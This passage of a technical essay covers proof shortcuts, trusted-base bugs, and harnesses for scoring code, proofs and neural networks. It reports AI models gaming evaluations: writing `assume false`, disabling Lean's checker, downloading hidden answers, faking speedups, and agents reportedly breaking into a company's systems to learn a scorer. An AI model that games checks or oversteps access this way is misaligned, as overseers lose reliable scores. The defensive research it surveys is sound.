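Axioms have a similar effect, because the programmer declares them true without proving them. Programmers can also tell Dafny or Verus to skip a method's body while letting the rest of the program rely on its postcondition. In Lean, `sorry` stands in for a missing proof. Lean's `native_decide` settles a claim by compiling and running a program, so the proof-checking core doesn't check the calculation. Dan Piponi, replying to regehr (2026) on Mastodon, wrote that OpenAI's Codex had used `native_decide` in a proof it generated for him, which meant he now had to trust Lean's runtime as well as its core.

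In *Fewer Assumptions by Design*, Antoneac, Lucanu and Gavrilut (2026) show how honest work can depend on these features. They used Claude to verify a doubly linked list in Rust, in which each element points to the elements before and after it. The number of `assume` statements fell from 75 to 11 over four phases. Verus then reported 45 items verified and no errors, but the 11 remaining assumptions still had no proof. All of them concerned how following the pointers relates to the order of the elements in the list.

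### What a model in training did with them

In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models to write programs and proofs for Dafny and for Nagini, a verifier for Python. The model received a fixed specification and had up to 20 turns to submit programs, read the verifier's errors and try again.

To avoid sparse rewards, which may have hampered one of Tan's training runs, Ma and colleagues gave partial credit, Ω, for the weighted share of a task's proof obligations that a program met. They fixed the list of obligations before the model started, so it could not raise its score by adding easy ones, such as an invariant that just says `true`. An audit then checked whether the program had changed the specification or used a shortcut. The score was:

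> s = Ω + 2 · [verified and passed the audit] − 1 · [changed the specification] − 3 · [used a shortcut]

Each bracket equals 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise. This gives the following order:

| What the model submitted | Score |
|---|---|
| A complete proof that passed the audit | 2 to 3 |
| An honest partial proof | 0 to 1 |
| A program with a changed specification | −1 to 0 |
| Nothing | −1.5 |
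| A program with a proof shortcut | −2 or lower |

The largest model, with 35 billion parameters, went from solving 66.1% of the held-out Dafny programming tasks to 93.5%. With a pass-or-fail reward instead, it reached 71.0%. These figures are slightly inflated because Ma and colleagues reported the checkpoint that did best on the held-out tasks.

At the start of training on Dafny, between 10% and 45% of submissions failed the audit, depending on model size. The share fell in every run and was close to zero for the largest model by the end. Some of the early failures may have come from careless copying. In one episode, the model submitted a program that Dafny accepted but differed from the given text in many places. The model restored the text on the next turn and passed both checks.

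The fall is good evidence that a penalty discourages shortcuts the audit can detect. The audit would count any other shortcut as a success, so the fall doesn't show whether the penalty affects those. The pass-or-fail reward also required sound proofs, so the comparison doesn't show how often a model would cheat without an audit.

In one episode, a model looked for a way around the ban. The task required a method that takes two numbers, x and y, and returns a whole number whose square lies strictly between them whenever y − x is more than 2. This is impossible when x is 4 and y is 8, because no square lies between them. The model worked this out and wrote `assume false`. Dafny reported that every obligation was proved, which would have earned 3 points without the audit, but the audit reduced the score to −3.

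The rejection message named `assume false` as the problem. On the next turn the model wrote: "I can't use `assume false`. But I can use `assume` for other things?" It drafted a version that assumed the postcondition directly, while noting that people generally consider this unsound. It reached its length limit before submitting anything, so it's unclear whether the second attempt would have worked. Ma and colleagues say that their check covers unchecked assumptions in general. Still, the episode shows a drawback of detailed error messages, which help an honest model fix a mistake but also show a dishonest one what to rephrase.

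### Why lists of banned words fail

A list of banned words has to include every feature that can skip a proof, in every version of the language. Ma and colleagues call such a check "only as strong as the construct list". A plain text search also rejects harmless programs that mention a banned word in a comment. Lean is especially hard to search because a file can define new notation and run its own programs while Lean processes it, so a banned feature can take effect without its name appearing in the text.

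Searching for banned words also misses changes to the program itself. *VeriSEA*, a 2026 paper on generating agents with formal guarantees, describes earlier research in which agents had to annotate Dafny programs. Some agents altered the program, for example a variable's initial value, so that their annotations would pass. Checkers that compared text strings missed these changes. *VeriSEA* recommends parsing the original program and the agent's version and comparing their structure.

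Ma and colleagues use the same approach for specifications. Their audit ignores changes in layout and comments but rejects any weakened postcondition, strengthened precondition or missing clause.

### Checking what the proof depends on

A harness can avoid most of these problems by never using the candidate's copy of the specification. It keeps its own file and inserts only the parts that the candidate may write, such as method bodies, invariants and supporting lemmas with their proofs. It can then parse those parts and allow only approved constructs. This is safer than banning harmful constructs, because an omission from the list makes the loop reject a good candidate rather than accept a bad one.

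Lean can also report which axioms a finished proof depends on. In this example, a placeholder "proves" that 2 + 2 = 5:

```
theorem wrong : 2 + 2 = 5 := by
  sorry

#print axioms wrong
-- 'wrong' depends on axioms: [sorryAx]
```

Lean's `#print axioms` command traces the dependencies of the finished proof, so it detects `sorry` even when new notation hides the word. Most mathematics in Lean needs only three standard axioms, and a harness can reject any proof that uses others. This also excludes proofs that use `native_decide`, which adds an axiom of its own.

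The axiom report is less reliable if the candidate's code has run in the same process, because that code may have tampered with Lean's records. In a January discussion, Hanson and GasStationManager (2026) examined a bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that had a clean axiom report and passed two checking tools, lean4checker and SafeVerify. Rute (2026) notes that lean4checker also doesn't check axioms or detect whether someone has removed the theorem to be proved.

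A third tool, Comparator, rejected the bogus proof. It exports the finished proof, checks the exported version separately and compares the theorem with a trusted statement of the problem. Lean's leaderboard for AI systems accepts only solutions that pass Comparator.

### The trusted base, layer by layer

A proof without shortcuts still depends on the tools that check it and run the program. These tools vary by verifier. Dafny, for example, relies on an SMT solver, while Lean relies mainly on its proof-checking core.

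| Layer | What it does | What an error could allow |
|---|---|---|
| Proof-checking core | Checks each step of a proof | A proof of a false statement |
| SMT solver | Decides proof obligations automatically | A false obligation that counts as proved |
| Translator | Turns code and specifications into logic | A valid proof about a different program |
| Compiler and runtime | Turn source code into a running program | A running program that differs from the proved one |
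| Hardware | Executes the program | Wrong results from correct code |

#### The proof-checking core

In July 2026, Lean's developers fixed two serious bugs in its core. Each could let a malicious program prove "false", from which any other theorem follows.

Patrick Hulin found the first with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. To exploit it, according to the Lean 4.32.1 notes (Lean, 2026), an attacker had to run code in the same process as the core, where cruder attacks were already possible. Comparator was not affected.

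The second bug was worse. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that if you take any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. Kumar's proof contained no placeholders, but it relied on an error in how the core handled certain nested data types. According to an account quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of "false" and reported it on 28 July, and the developers had a fix within an hour.

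Lean (2026) acknowledged in the notes for version 4.32.2 that this bug could get past Comparator. It could also get past an axiom check because the false proof used no axioms, according to Lutra Security's vulnerability record, *CVE-2026-72844* (2026).

#### The SMT solver

An SMT solver checks an obligation by testing whether its negation can be satisfied. If the solver wrongly reports that it can't, the verifier may accept a bad program. The opposite error makes the verifier reject a good program, so the loop loses a candidate but can't use the error to get a bad program accepted.

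Z3's *[nseq] Soundness bug* (2026), a report drafted by a Copilot agent, describes an error of the second type. One of Z3's solvers for text strings wrongly reported that some formulas could be satisfied.

TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* describes a more worrying case, a misplaced overflow check in cvc5, another widely used solver. TBTL found the bug while testing its own verifier for cryptographic programs. It warned that the bug could invalidate proofs about such programs, and contributed a fix.

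#### The translator

Verus translates Rust code into formulas for Z3, and Aeneas translates it into functions for a proof assistant. If either tool mistranslates an instruction, the proof may be valid but describe a different program from the one that runs.

Developers can look for such errors by fuzzing, which means running a tool on many automatically generated inputs. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) reports that fuzzing led to 50 bug fixes in Frama-C, a tool for analysing C programs. Researchers have also fuzzed Dafny's verifier and compiler.

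A fixed translator applies the same rules to every candidate, so developers can test it, and any correction applies to all candidates. An optimisation loop may still find programs that the translator gets wrong. A language model is harder to trust as a translator because it can translate the same code differently each time, and comments in the code may influence the result. If the model that writes the candidate also writes the translation, it can describe a different program that is easier to prove correct.

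Ma and colleagues' experiment with real software shows that a proof can succeed even when the actual code fails. The model had to fix a reported problem in a Python project and write a separate Nagini program that captured the required behaviour. Nagini checked only the separate program, and ordinary tests checked the fix. In the final evaluation of the better run, the model produced a verified Nagini program for 87.2% of the 109 problems, but a working fix for only 72.5%. For at least 16 problems, therefore, the proof succeeded and the fix failed. The proofs could still be correct, because nothing in the setup required the two programs to match.

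#### The compiler and runtime

Dafny proves facts about source code, so if the compiler makes a mistake, the proof no longer applies to the running program. Reviewing the source won't reveal the problem, which is why *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* calls such bugs "particularly insidious".

The runtime, the supporting code that every compiled program uses, can fail in the same way. kirancodes.me (2026) describes fuzzing lean-zip, a file-compression library written in Lean with proofs about its code. A malformed ZIP file could make Lean's runtime write past the end of a block of memory. The proofs didn't cover the runtime, so they couldn't prevent this. A fix was awaiting approval when the post appeared.

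Faults outside the core can also produce false proofs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean displaying check marks beside a nonsensical proof. While using GPT-5.6 to review code, the security company had found a bug in a low-level function that cuts up text. It stressed that the core was sound, and Lean's developers have fixed the function.

#### The hardware

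In 1994 users discovered that Intel's Pentium processor gave slightly wrong answers to some divisions. A proof about a program's source code or machine code would not have revealed this, because it would have assumed that the processor divided correctly. Intel corrected the design and offered to replace the chips.

Chip designers now use formal verification, including equivalence checkers that compare a hardware design with a C program. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* describes Equifuzz, a fuzzer that found several soundness bugs in major commercial equivalence checkers. The vendors confirmed and fixed the bugs.

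### Checking a proof twice

A small proof-checking core reduces how much software people have to trust. An optimiser can pass off a false proof only by finding a fault in the core or in how the harness uses it. SMT solvers are much larger, but some can output proofs that a small checker can confirm.

This matters most when nobody can read the proof. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced in November 2026 that he had used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean. The organisation that develops Lean ran it through the checker and declared "full confidence" in it.

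A small core is also easier to rewrite from scratch. Nanoda, an independent version in Rust, checks exported Lean proofs and lets users choose which axioms to permit, according to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanoda"*. The arena tests whether such checkers accept valid proofs and reject bogus ones. In Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"*, an experimental variant of nanoda rejected all 49 bogus proofs and accepted 100 of the 102 valid ones. These results are reassuring about known kinds of error, but no test suite can show that a checker has no others.

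A second core works very well against accidental errors. Suppose, for illustration, that each core wrongly accepts one faulty proof in 10,000 and that their mistakes are independent. Both would then accept only one faulty proof in 100 million.

An optimiser can do much better than chance, because it can look for one bug in each core and write a proof that exploits both. Kumar did this with his disproof of the Collatz conjecture. Nanoda didn't have Lean's bug, but it had a different one, and Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* points out that the disproof passed both checks. Nanoda's developers had just fixed their bug, so the Lean project advised users to upgrade both tools.

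AI systems helped find several of the bugs described here. People directed that work, but a loop that rewards accepted proofs could find similar bugs without anyone asking it to. Its operators can limit the damage by saving every accepted proof and checking it again whenever a core is updated. A proof that depended on a bug should fail once an update fixes the bug, and the operators can then discard the candidate and any later ones built from it.

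## Scores that can be proved, scores that must be measured, and the harness

An optimisation loop needs a score to choose between candidates, even if all of them have passed a verifier. Some scores are mathematical facts about the candidate, and anyone can confirm them without trusting the search or the harness. But a harness has to measure running time on a real machine, and the measurement can't be trusted if the candidate can tamper with the harness.

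### Scores that anyone can check

The usual way to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices, A and B, takes eight multiplications. Each of the four entries of the result C is the sum of two products, such as c12 = a11·b12 + a12·b22. In 1969 Volker Strassen published a scheme that needs only seven:

```
m1 = (a11 + a22) * (b11 + b22)
m2 = (a21 + a22) * b11
m3 = a11 * (b12 - b22)
m4 = a22 * (b21 - b11)
m5 = (a11 + a12) * b22
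m6 = (a21 - a11) * (b11 + b12)
m7 = (a12 - a22) * (b21 + b22)

c11 = m1 + m4 - m5 + m7
c12 = m3 + m5
c21 = m2 + m4
c22 = m1 - m2 + m3 + m6
```

If the score is the number of multiplications, anyone can read it off the list. Checking that the scheme is correct only takes some algebra. For c12, m3 + m5 expands to:

> a11·b12 − a11·b22 + a11·b22 + a12·b22

The two middle terms cancel and leave the right answer.

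There are 16 ways to pair an entry of A with an entry of B. In the expansion of c12, a11·b12 and a12·b22 must have the coefficient 1, and the other 14 pairs must have the coefficient 0. Each entry of C gives 16 equations like this, so there are 64 equations between whole numbers to check. If they all hold, the scheme works for every pair of 2 × 2 matrices, and if any fails, it gives a wrong answer for some pair, so the check is sound and complete. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out such a check, because a scheme is a table of coefficients and can't branch or loop.

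The check has to be exact, because approximate schemes sometimes need fewer multiplications. Computing the exact product of a 3 × 2 matrix and a 2 × 2 matrix takes at least 11 multiplications, but in 1979 Dario Bini and colleagues found a way to get as close as you like with ten. An evaluator that tested schemes on random matrices and allowed a small error could accept this one and report an impossible record.

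AlphaEvolve, an optimisation loop that Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses language models to rewrite programs, which in this case search for matrix multiplication schemes. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), it matched the best known number of multiplications for 38 of 54 matrix sizes and beat it for 14. For a 3 × 4 matrix times a 4 × 7 matrix, it reduced the number from 66 to 63. Its most famous scheme multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the 49 (7 × 7) needed when Strassen's scheme is applied twice.

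The same method can check these schemes. The 4 × 4 case requires 4,096 equations and the scheme with 63 multiplications requires 7,056, which a computer can check almost instantly. Other mathematicians have also worked directly with the schemes. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) converts the scheme with 63 multiplications from complex coefficients to fractions and writes it out in full.

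That paper also removes the need for complex numbers in the 4 × 4 case. One complex multiplication takes three or four real ones, so for matrices of real numbers, a scheme with 48 complex multiplications could require more work than Strassen's, which uses 49 real ones. A specification for this search therefore has to define which numbers a scheme may use.

Other scores take more work to check. The exponent ω is the smallest number such that two large n × n matrices can be multiplied in roughly n^ω operations. Strassen's scheme shows that ω is at most about 2.81, and later work has lowered that bound considerably. In *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026), AlphaEvolve rewrote a program that outputs a bound on ω after running for about five hours on one graphics processor.

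The program uses floating-point arithmetic, so a low bound could come from rounding errors. The researchers converted the final solution to fractions and recalculated everything exactly. Logarithms aren't fractions, so they replaced each one with a fraction on the safe side of its true value. For example, the natural logarithm of 3 is 1.0986…, so a proof that needs it to be large enough can use 1.098 but not 1.099. If the search had exploited rounding errors, the exact calculation would have exposed the false bound. The researchers promise to release the solution and the checking code, which outsiders need to repeat the calculation.

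An exact check still covers only the cases it scores. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes a problem where AlphaEvolve was prompted to find a construction for every whole number n but scored only on perfect squares. It found the best construction for all perfect squares, but on other values of n, one of its programs was only sometimes optimal. The program's score was accurate, but checking every n would have required a proof about the program.

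### Why fewer multiplications may not save time

Strassen's scheme for multiplying two 2 × 2 matrices uses one fewer multiplication than the ordinary method but 14 more additions and subtractions, so it takes 25 operations instead of 12. The scheme in *A 60-Addition, Rank-23 Scheme for Exact 3x3 Matrix Multiplication* (2025) uses 23 multiplications and 60 additions, a total of 83 operations compared with the ordinary method's 45. On modern chips, adding two numbers takes about as long as multiplying them, so neither scheme saves time on small matrices.

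The schemes save operations when each entry is itself a large matrix. Multiplying two k × k blocks takes 2k³ − k² operations, while adding them takes only k². Strassen's scheme therefore uses fewer operations when 2k³ − k² is more than 14k², which means blocks of size 8 or larger. In practice the blocks usually have to be much larger for the code to run faster, because additions move a lot of data for little arithmetic and can't use a graphics processor's tensor cores. Finding out whether a scheme speeds up the code therefore still requires timing it.

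### Reported times that are impossible

No practical proof can predict exactly how long a program takes on a graphics processor. The time depends on the clock speed, the temperature, what is in the caches and scheduling rules that the manufacturer doesn't publish. But simple arithmetic can show that some reported times are impossible. A chip can do only so many operations per second and fetch only so many bytes per second from its main memory, so:

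> time ≥ max(operations / peak rate, bytes / bandwidth)

The formula takes the larger of the two because the chip can calculate and fetch data at the same time.

SOL-ExecBench, the Nvidia benchmark whose harness rejected 589 submissions for gaming, has a bound like this for each problem. Lin and colleagues give the example of a matrix multiplication followed by an addition, from the language model Jamba. The program has to move about 126 MB and do about 427 operations per byte, or 54 billion operations. Moving the data at 8 TB per second takes at least 0.016 milliseconds. The arithmetic takes at least 0.06 milliseconds, which implies a peak rate of around 900 trillion operations per second. The bound is the longer of these two times, 0.06 milliseconds.

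If the harness reported 0.02 milliseconds, the program would have had to calculate at three times the peak rate. Something would have to be wrong with the timer, the program or the bound. When Lin and colleagues see a time below the bound, they review the bound and inspect the program for gaming.

A time above the bound could still be false. If the PyTorch reference takes 1.2 milliseconds, a program that fakes a 15-fold speedup would report 0.08 milliseconds, which is physically possible. The check works best against exploits that report extreme speedups, such as empty programs that appear to finish instantly.

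The bound itself can also be wrong:

- If the data is already in the chip's cache, the program doesn't have to fetch it from main memory. The harness overwrites a 256 MB block of memory before each timed run to clear the cache. In the Jamba example the arithmetic sets the bound, so cached data would make no difference.
- A better algorithm may need fewer operations. One round of Strassen's scheme removes an eighth of the multiplications, which would lower the Jamba bound to about 0.053 milliseconds. Lin and colleagues' tool looks only at the sizes of the arrays, so it also misses savings from their contents, such as a matrix that is mostly zeros.
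- Lower precision raises the peak rate. If the task forbids it, a time below the bound may expose a program that uses it anyway.
- The tool has to translate each PyTorch operation into a standard mathematical form before it can count the work. For unfamiliar operations, a language model writes the translation and the tool tests it against PyTorch, so an error could get through.

The bound also gives a better score than speedup over PyTorch. Lin and colleagues give a candidate 0.5 for matching a strong baseline and 1 for reaching the bound:

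> score = (B − L) / ((T − L) + (B − L))

Here T is the candidate's time, B is the baseline's time and L is the lower bound. If L is 0.06 milliseconds and B is 0.12, a candidate that takes 0.08 scores 0.75. The score can't exceed 1 as long as the harness rejects times below L, so one exploit can't inflate an average the way a false 100-fold speedup can. Lin and colleagues found almost no correlation between speedup over PyTorch and closeness to the bound, so a program could run ten times as fast as PyTorch and still take ten times as long as the bound.

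For some simple processors, engineers can also prove an upper limit on running time. This is called worst-case execution-time analysis, and it is used for systems such as aircraft controls, where a late answer can be as dangerous as a wrong one. For example, a loop that runs at most 99 times and takes at most eight clock cycles per pass will finish within 792 cycles. If one step in each pass could take either one cycle or 200, depending on the cache, the limit would rise above 19,000 cycles unless the analysis could show which case applies. A graphics processor has many such uncertainties, so a provable limit would usually be far above the real running time and of little help in choosing the fastest program.

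### Keeping the candidate away from its score

If the score has to come from a measurement, the harness needs protection. The property it should have is non-interference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined for computer security in 1982. In an optimisation loop, it means that the candidate can affect the score only through its declared output. For any two candidates c and d:

> if output(c) = output(d), then score(c) = score(d)

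Suppose two programs both return 7 as the largest element of a list, but one also edits the file that stores the scores. Non-interference requires both to get the same score. When the loop rewards speed, running time counts as part of the output, provided the program can't control the clock that measures it.

The usual way to approach non-interference is isolation. In the optimisation tasks of *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026), a benchmark of long programming projects, for example, the harness copies the agent's work into a separate container and rebuilds the program from source. It runs the result under a user account that can't write to the score file or read the expected outputs. It also builds its own timer and uses different inputs for the correctness check and the speed test.

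Even so, in an early version of one task, a program that stored its answers scored a 194-fold speedup, while the benchmark's own solution reached only 38-fold. The researchers fixed this by changing the inputs on every timed call. Isolation alone could not have stopped the program, because the program never touched the harness.

#### A formal model of the harness

Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026), in *BenchShield*, modelled the path from an agent's work to its score in TLA+, a language for describing a system's states and the steps between them. The model has six phases: setup, the agent's work, handover of the output, scoring, collection of the score, and release of logs and feedback. A model checker, which explores every state that a finite model can reach, looks for violations of six conditions:

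1. The agent can't see hidden tests or answers.
2. The agent can't change anything that belongs to the evaluator.
3. Only the declared output reaches the evaluator.
4. The reported score comes from the evaluator.
5. A crash, timeout or malformed output never counts as a pass.
6. Logs, feedback and leftover files don't leak protected information or affect later runs.

The model checker also verifies that an honest agent can still finish the task. This check is needed because a harness that blocked everything would meet all six conditions. Zheng and colleagues list a seventh condition, that a pass means the agent did the intended task, but the model checker can't enforce it.

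These proofs are about the model, so for a real benchmark somebody still has to show that the file permissions, network rules and containers behave as they do in the model. BenchShield collects evidence of this during each run, but that evidence is reliable only if the operating system and the container software can be trusted.

Two cases from the benchmark Terminal-Bench 3 show why separating the evaluator isn't enough. In the first, an agent had to prove a theorem in Lean, and its submission included a setting that turned off the proof-checking core. The isolated evaluator rebuilt the project with that setting and gave full marks. The agent had used only its declared output, so the simple definition of non-interference above does not rule this out. The harness should have supplied the settings and accepted only the proof from the agent.

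In the second case, an agent had to work out which billing records belonged to the same customer. It downloaded the hidden answers from the benchmark's public repository, submitted them in the required format, and passed all ten tests. Another run solved the task honestly and got the same score.

BenchShield looks for exploits before and during a run. Before the run, it traces how the agent's influence or protected information could reach somewhere it shouldn't. Zheng and colleagues tested this on known exploits from three benchmarks. Over five attempts per task, BenchShield found every step of 77% to 100% of the exploits, depending on the benchmark. BenchJack, an earlier tool that searches for a fixed list of weaknesses, found 23% to 94%.

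During the run, BenchShield records what crosses each boundary, and language models judge anything that needs interpretation. Zheng and colleagues tested 144 runs:

| Type of run | Correct verdict | Wrong verdict | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest run, no known weakness | 34 | 0 | 0 |
| Honest run on a task with a weakness | 37 | 3 | 10 |
| Exploit | 50 | 2 | 8 |

The paper reports 96% accuracy, excluding the 18 runs without a verdict. Counting those as failures lowers it to 84%. Both figures are much higher than the 36% accuracy of a language model that saw only the agent's transcript and the task's result. BenchShield also never certified an exploit as a clean run. But language models contributed to these verdicts, so the results measure the whole system and don't follow from the formal model.

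Zheng and colleagues also estimated how much each common protection would have helped on its own. Running the evaluator in a separate environment would have helped most, closing the exploit routes in 82% to 95% of the affected tasks for each of the first four conditions. Running the agent without administrator rights would have closed about half of the routes to hidden information and to the evaluator's files. Blocking network access would have closed only 2%, because most of the exploits were local. None of these protections would have helped with failures that count as passes, or with tests that accept the wrong thing.

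In the formal model, a separate environment fully enforces conditions 1, 3 and 4. The measured figures are lower because the model leaves out some details. For example, it treats a declared output file as a single object, so it can't represent harmful content hidden inside it.

#### Tests that contradict the task

Even a perfectly isolated evaluator is useless if its tests contradict the task's instructions, because an agent can then pass only by gaming the tests. In one example, a corrupted test led an agent to remove a security measure it had been instructed to keep, and the agent then reported that every test passed.

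Biyani and Dvijotham (2026), in *SpecGuard*, try to prove such conflicts before an agent starts work. One language-model agent reads the task description and the existing code, but not the tests, and writes a specification in Lean that can run as a program. Another translates the tests into Lean. A third writes a connector that feeds each test's inputs to the specification. Lean's proof-checking core then confirms whether the specification fails a test. The claim that SpecGuard aims to prove is:

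> there is no program f such that f meets the specification and f passes the tests

Suppose the description asks for the largest element of a list, but a test expects 5 for the list [5, 3, 7]. The specification returns 7, so any program that agrees with the specification fails the test. The proof is easy because Lean only has to run the specification and compare two numbers. It is harder to make sure that the specification, the translated tests and the connector match the originals, and Lean can't check that.

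Biyani and Dvijotham evaluated the system on 349 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real changes to Python projects. They had altered the tests so that every task contained a conflict. They compared SpecGuard with a majority vote of five language-model judgments, using GPT-5.6 Sol for both:

| | SpecGuard | Language-model vote |
|---|---|---|
| Reported a conflict | 57.0% | 60.2% |
| Proved the conflict in Lean | 51.1% | none |
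| Wrongly reported no conflict | 8.1% | 39.8% |
| Inconclusive | 34.9% | 0% |
| False alarms on the original tasks | 6.0% | 2.3% |

(The 60.2% is the share left after subtracting the vote's misses.) SpecGuard didn't find more conflicts than the vote, but it returned "inconclusive" where the vote gave a wrong answer. That is why it missed almost five times fewer conflicts, the result the paper emphasises. The inconclusive results are useful if someone reviews them. Holding back both the reported conflicts and the inconclusive tasks would catch about 92% of the conflicts, but also hold back about 24% of the sound tasks. With Claude Fable 5, SpecGuard reported 72.8% of the conflicts, the best result of the four models tested.

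A manual review of 60 proved conflicts found that 52 had faithful formalisations, two were weak and six were spurious. Every altered task did contain a conflict, so a spurious proof can give the right verdict for the wrong reason. In a separate review of 99 wrong verdicts, 69% came from the connector and none from Lean's proof checking.

Some proofs also seem to go further than the description supports. In 51 of the 349 tasks, the altered test concerned behaviour that the description never mentions. Biyani and Dvijotham say that "inconclusive" is the right answer for these tasks, yet SpecGuard proved a conflict in 32% of its runs on them. The existing code may have made the intended behaviour clear in some cases, but in others the specification may have been a good guess.

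SpecGuard also detected some real mistakes. Of 22 conflicts that the researchers collected from GitHub projects, it reported nine and proved eight of those. It classed 12 as inconclusive and missed one. SpecGuard assumes that the task description is right, so it can't help when the description is wrong.

### Attacking and repairing evaluators

Most evaluators have no formal model, and building one takes time. The alternative is to attack the evaluator, fix the weaknesses this reveals and attack it again. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) automated this with three language-model agents. The hacker tries to pass without doing the task, the fixer changes the evaluator to block the exploit, and the solver checks that honest work still passes.

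They used Gemini 3 Flash as the hacker and fixer, then tested the repaired evaluators against the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro. On KernelBench, the success rate of publicly known exploits fell from 62% to 0%. On Terminal Bench, a set of command-line tasks, it fell only from 50% to 39%. All of KernelBench's simplest tasks share one evaluator, so a repair found on one task can protect the rest, whereas Terminal Bench has different tests for each task.

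Repairs can also block honest work. On KernelBench, the researchers saved time by checking each repair only against a reference solution. The fixer banned a legitimate way of compiling GPU kernels, and nothing flagged the mistake because the reference solution didn't use that method.

Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, combined this method with isolation. (The "verifiers" in the title are evaluators, with tests and no proofs.) They first moved each evaluator to a separate environment, then ran up to 15 rounds of attack and repair. The hackers and fixers were smaller models than the ones that attacked the finished evaluators. The table shows how often attacks by Claude Opus 5 succeeded:

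| Benchmark | Could the attacker read the evaluator's code? | Original | After separation | After repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelBench | No | 93.1% | 3.1% | 0% |
| KernelBench | Yes | 98.1% | 92.5% | 81.1% |
| Terminal Bench | No | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Terminal Bench | Yes | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |

Honest attempts still passed about as often as before. This depended on careful checks of each repair. Without those checks, the success rate of honest attempts on Terminal Bench fell from 91.2% to 71.2%.

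The results are excellent when the attacker can't read the evaluator's code but poor when it can. More rounds helped only slowly. On Terminal Bench, the success rate of attackers who could read the code fell to 72.9% after five rounds and 63.1% after 15. The evaluators therefore still relied heavily on secrecy, which fails if agents can find out how the evaluators work. METR reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation in July. The agents seem to have done this mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked.

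Even the 0% on KernelBench doesn't rule out exploits. It comes from 159 failed attempts, three on each of 53 tasks. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as 1.9% at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, a loop that drew 40 candidates would more likely than not find an exploit. Ordinary optimisers may succeed less often, because Zeng, Zhong and colleagues told their attackers to cheat.

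## Checking trained neural networks

An optimisation loop can also produce a trained neural network, which is much harder to specify than a GPU kernel. Its behaviour depends on weights that nobody wrote by hand. There is seldom a reference program to compare it with, because people usually train networks for tasks they don't know how to program correctly, such as recognising road signs.

Current tools therefore prove narrower claims. For a network N, a region R of possible inputs and a set S of acceptable outputs, they try to prove that:

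> N(x) is in S for every x in R

R is the precondition and S is the postcondition. The most common claim of this kind is local robustness, where R contains every version of one photograph with no pixel changed by more than a small amount ε, and S contains the outputs that give the photograph the right label. Other claims limit the error of a network that predicts where a database stores a record, or require a larger estimate for a larger input.

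### Bounding the output over a region

Many networks are built from units that use ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Two such units are enough to show how the tools work:

> y = relu(x) − relu(x − 1)

Suppose x can be anything from 0.9 to 1.1, and the claim is that y never exceeds 1.05. The method that needs the least computation passes intervals through the network one step at a time. Over this region relu(x) lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and relu(x − 1) lies between 0 and 0.1. Their difference, y, therefore lies between 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and 1.1 − 0 = 1.1, which doesn't prove the claim because the upper bound is above 1.05.

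The claim is true, however, because y lies between 0.9 and 1.0. The interval method treats the two terms as if they could vary independently, so it allows a value of 1.1, which would require x to be 1.1 in the first term and no more than 1 in the second. The method is sound, since the true range always lies inside the computed one, but it isn't complete.

A tool can recover the true range by splitting the region at x = 1, where the second unit switches on, and keeping the formulas instead of only their intervals:

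- For x from 0.9 to 1, the second unit gives 0, so y = x, which lies between 0.9 and 1.0.
- For x from 1 to 1.1, y = x − (x − 1) = 1.

The formulas matter as much as the split. With intervals alone, the upper half would still give a range of 0.9 to 1.1.

Straight lines can sometimes make the split unnecessary. Over this region, the second unit stays between two lines:

> x − 1 ≤ relu(x − 1) ≤ 0.5x − 0.45

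Since relu(x) is x here, y is at least 0.5x + 0.45, which is never below 0.9, and at most x − (x − 1), which is 1. A tool called α,β-CROWN used this approach to win the contest described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). It adjusts the slopes of the lines to get the tightest bounds it can, and splits the problem when the bounds are still too loose.

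### Why the number of cases can explode

A ReLU unit needs to be split into cases only if its input can be either negative or positive within the region. Each of these units has two cases, so n of them produce up to 2ⁿ combinations. ACAS Xu, one of the oldest test problems in the field, uses networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 ReLU units, which produce up to 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations.

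Tools can still prove many claims about these networks in a few seconds, because most units stay on one side of zero over a small region and a single bound can settle a huge number of combinations at once. But no known method avoids exponential growth in the number of combinations in every case. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that violates such a claim is NP-complete. A method that was fast for every network would therefore also solve a large family of hard problems quickly, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

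One of those problems is to find true or false values for a set of variables that satisfy a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". SAT ReLU, a benchmark in the competition, turns puzzles of this kind into networks. Each input is a number from 0 to 1 that stands for one variable. The network can be built from two kinds of expression:

> relu(1 − a − b − (1 − c))
>
> relu(x) − relu(2x − 1)

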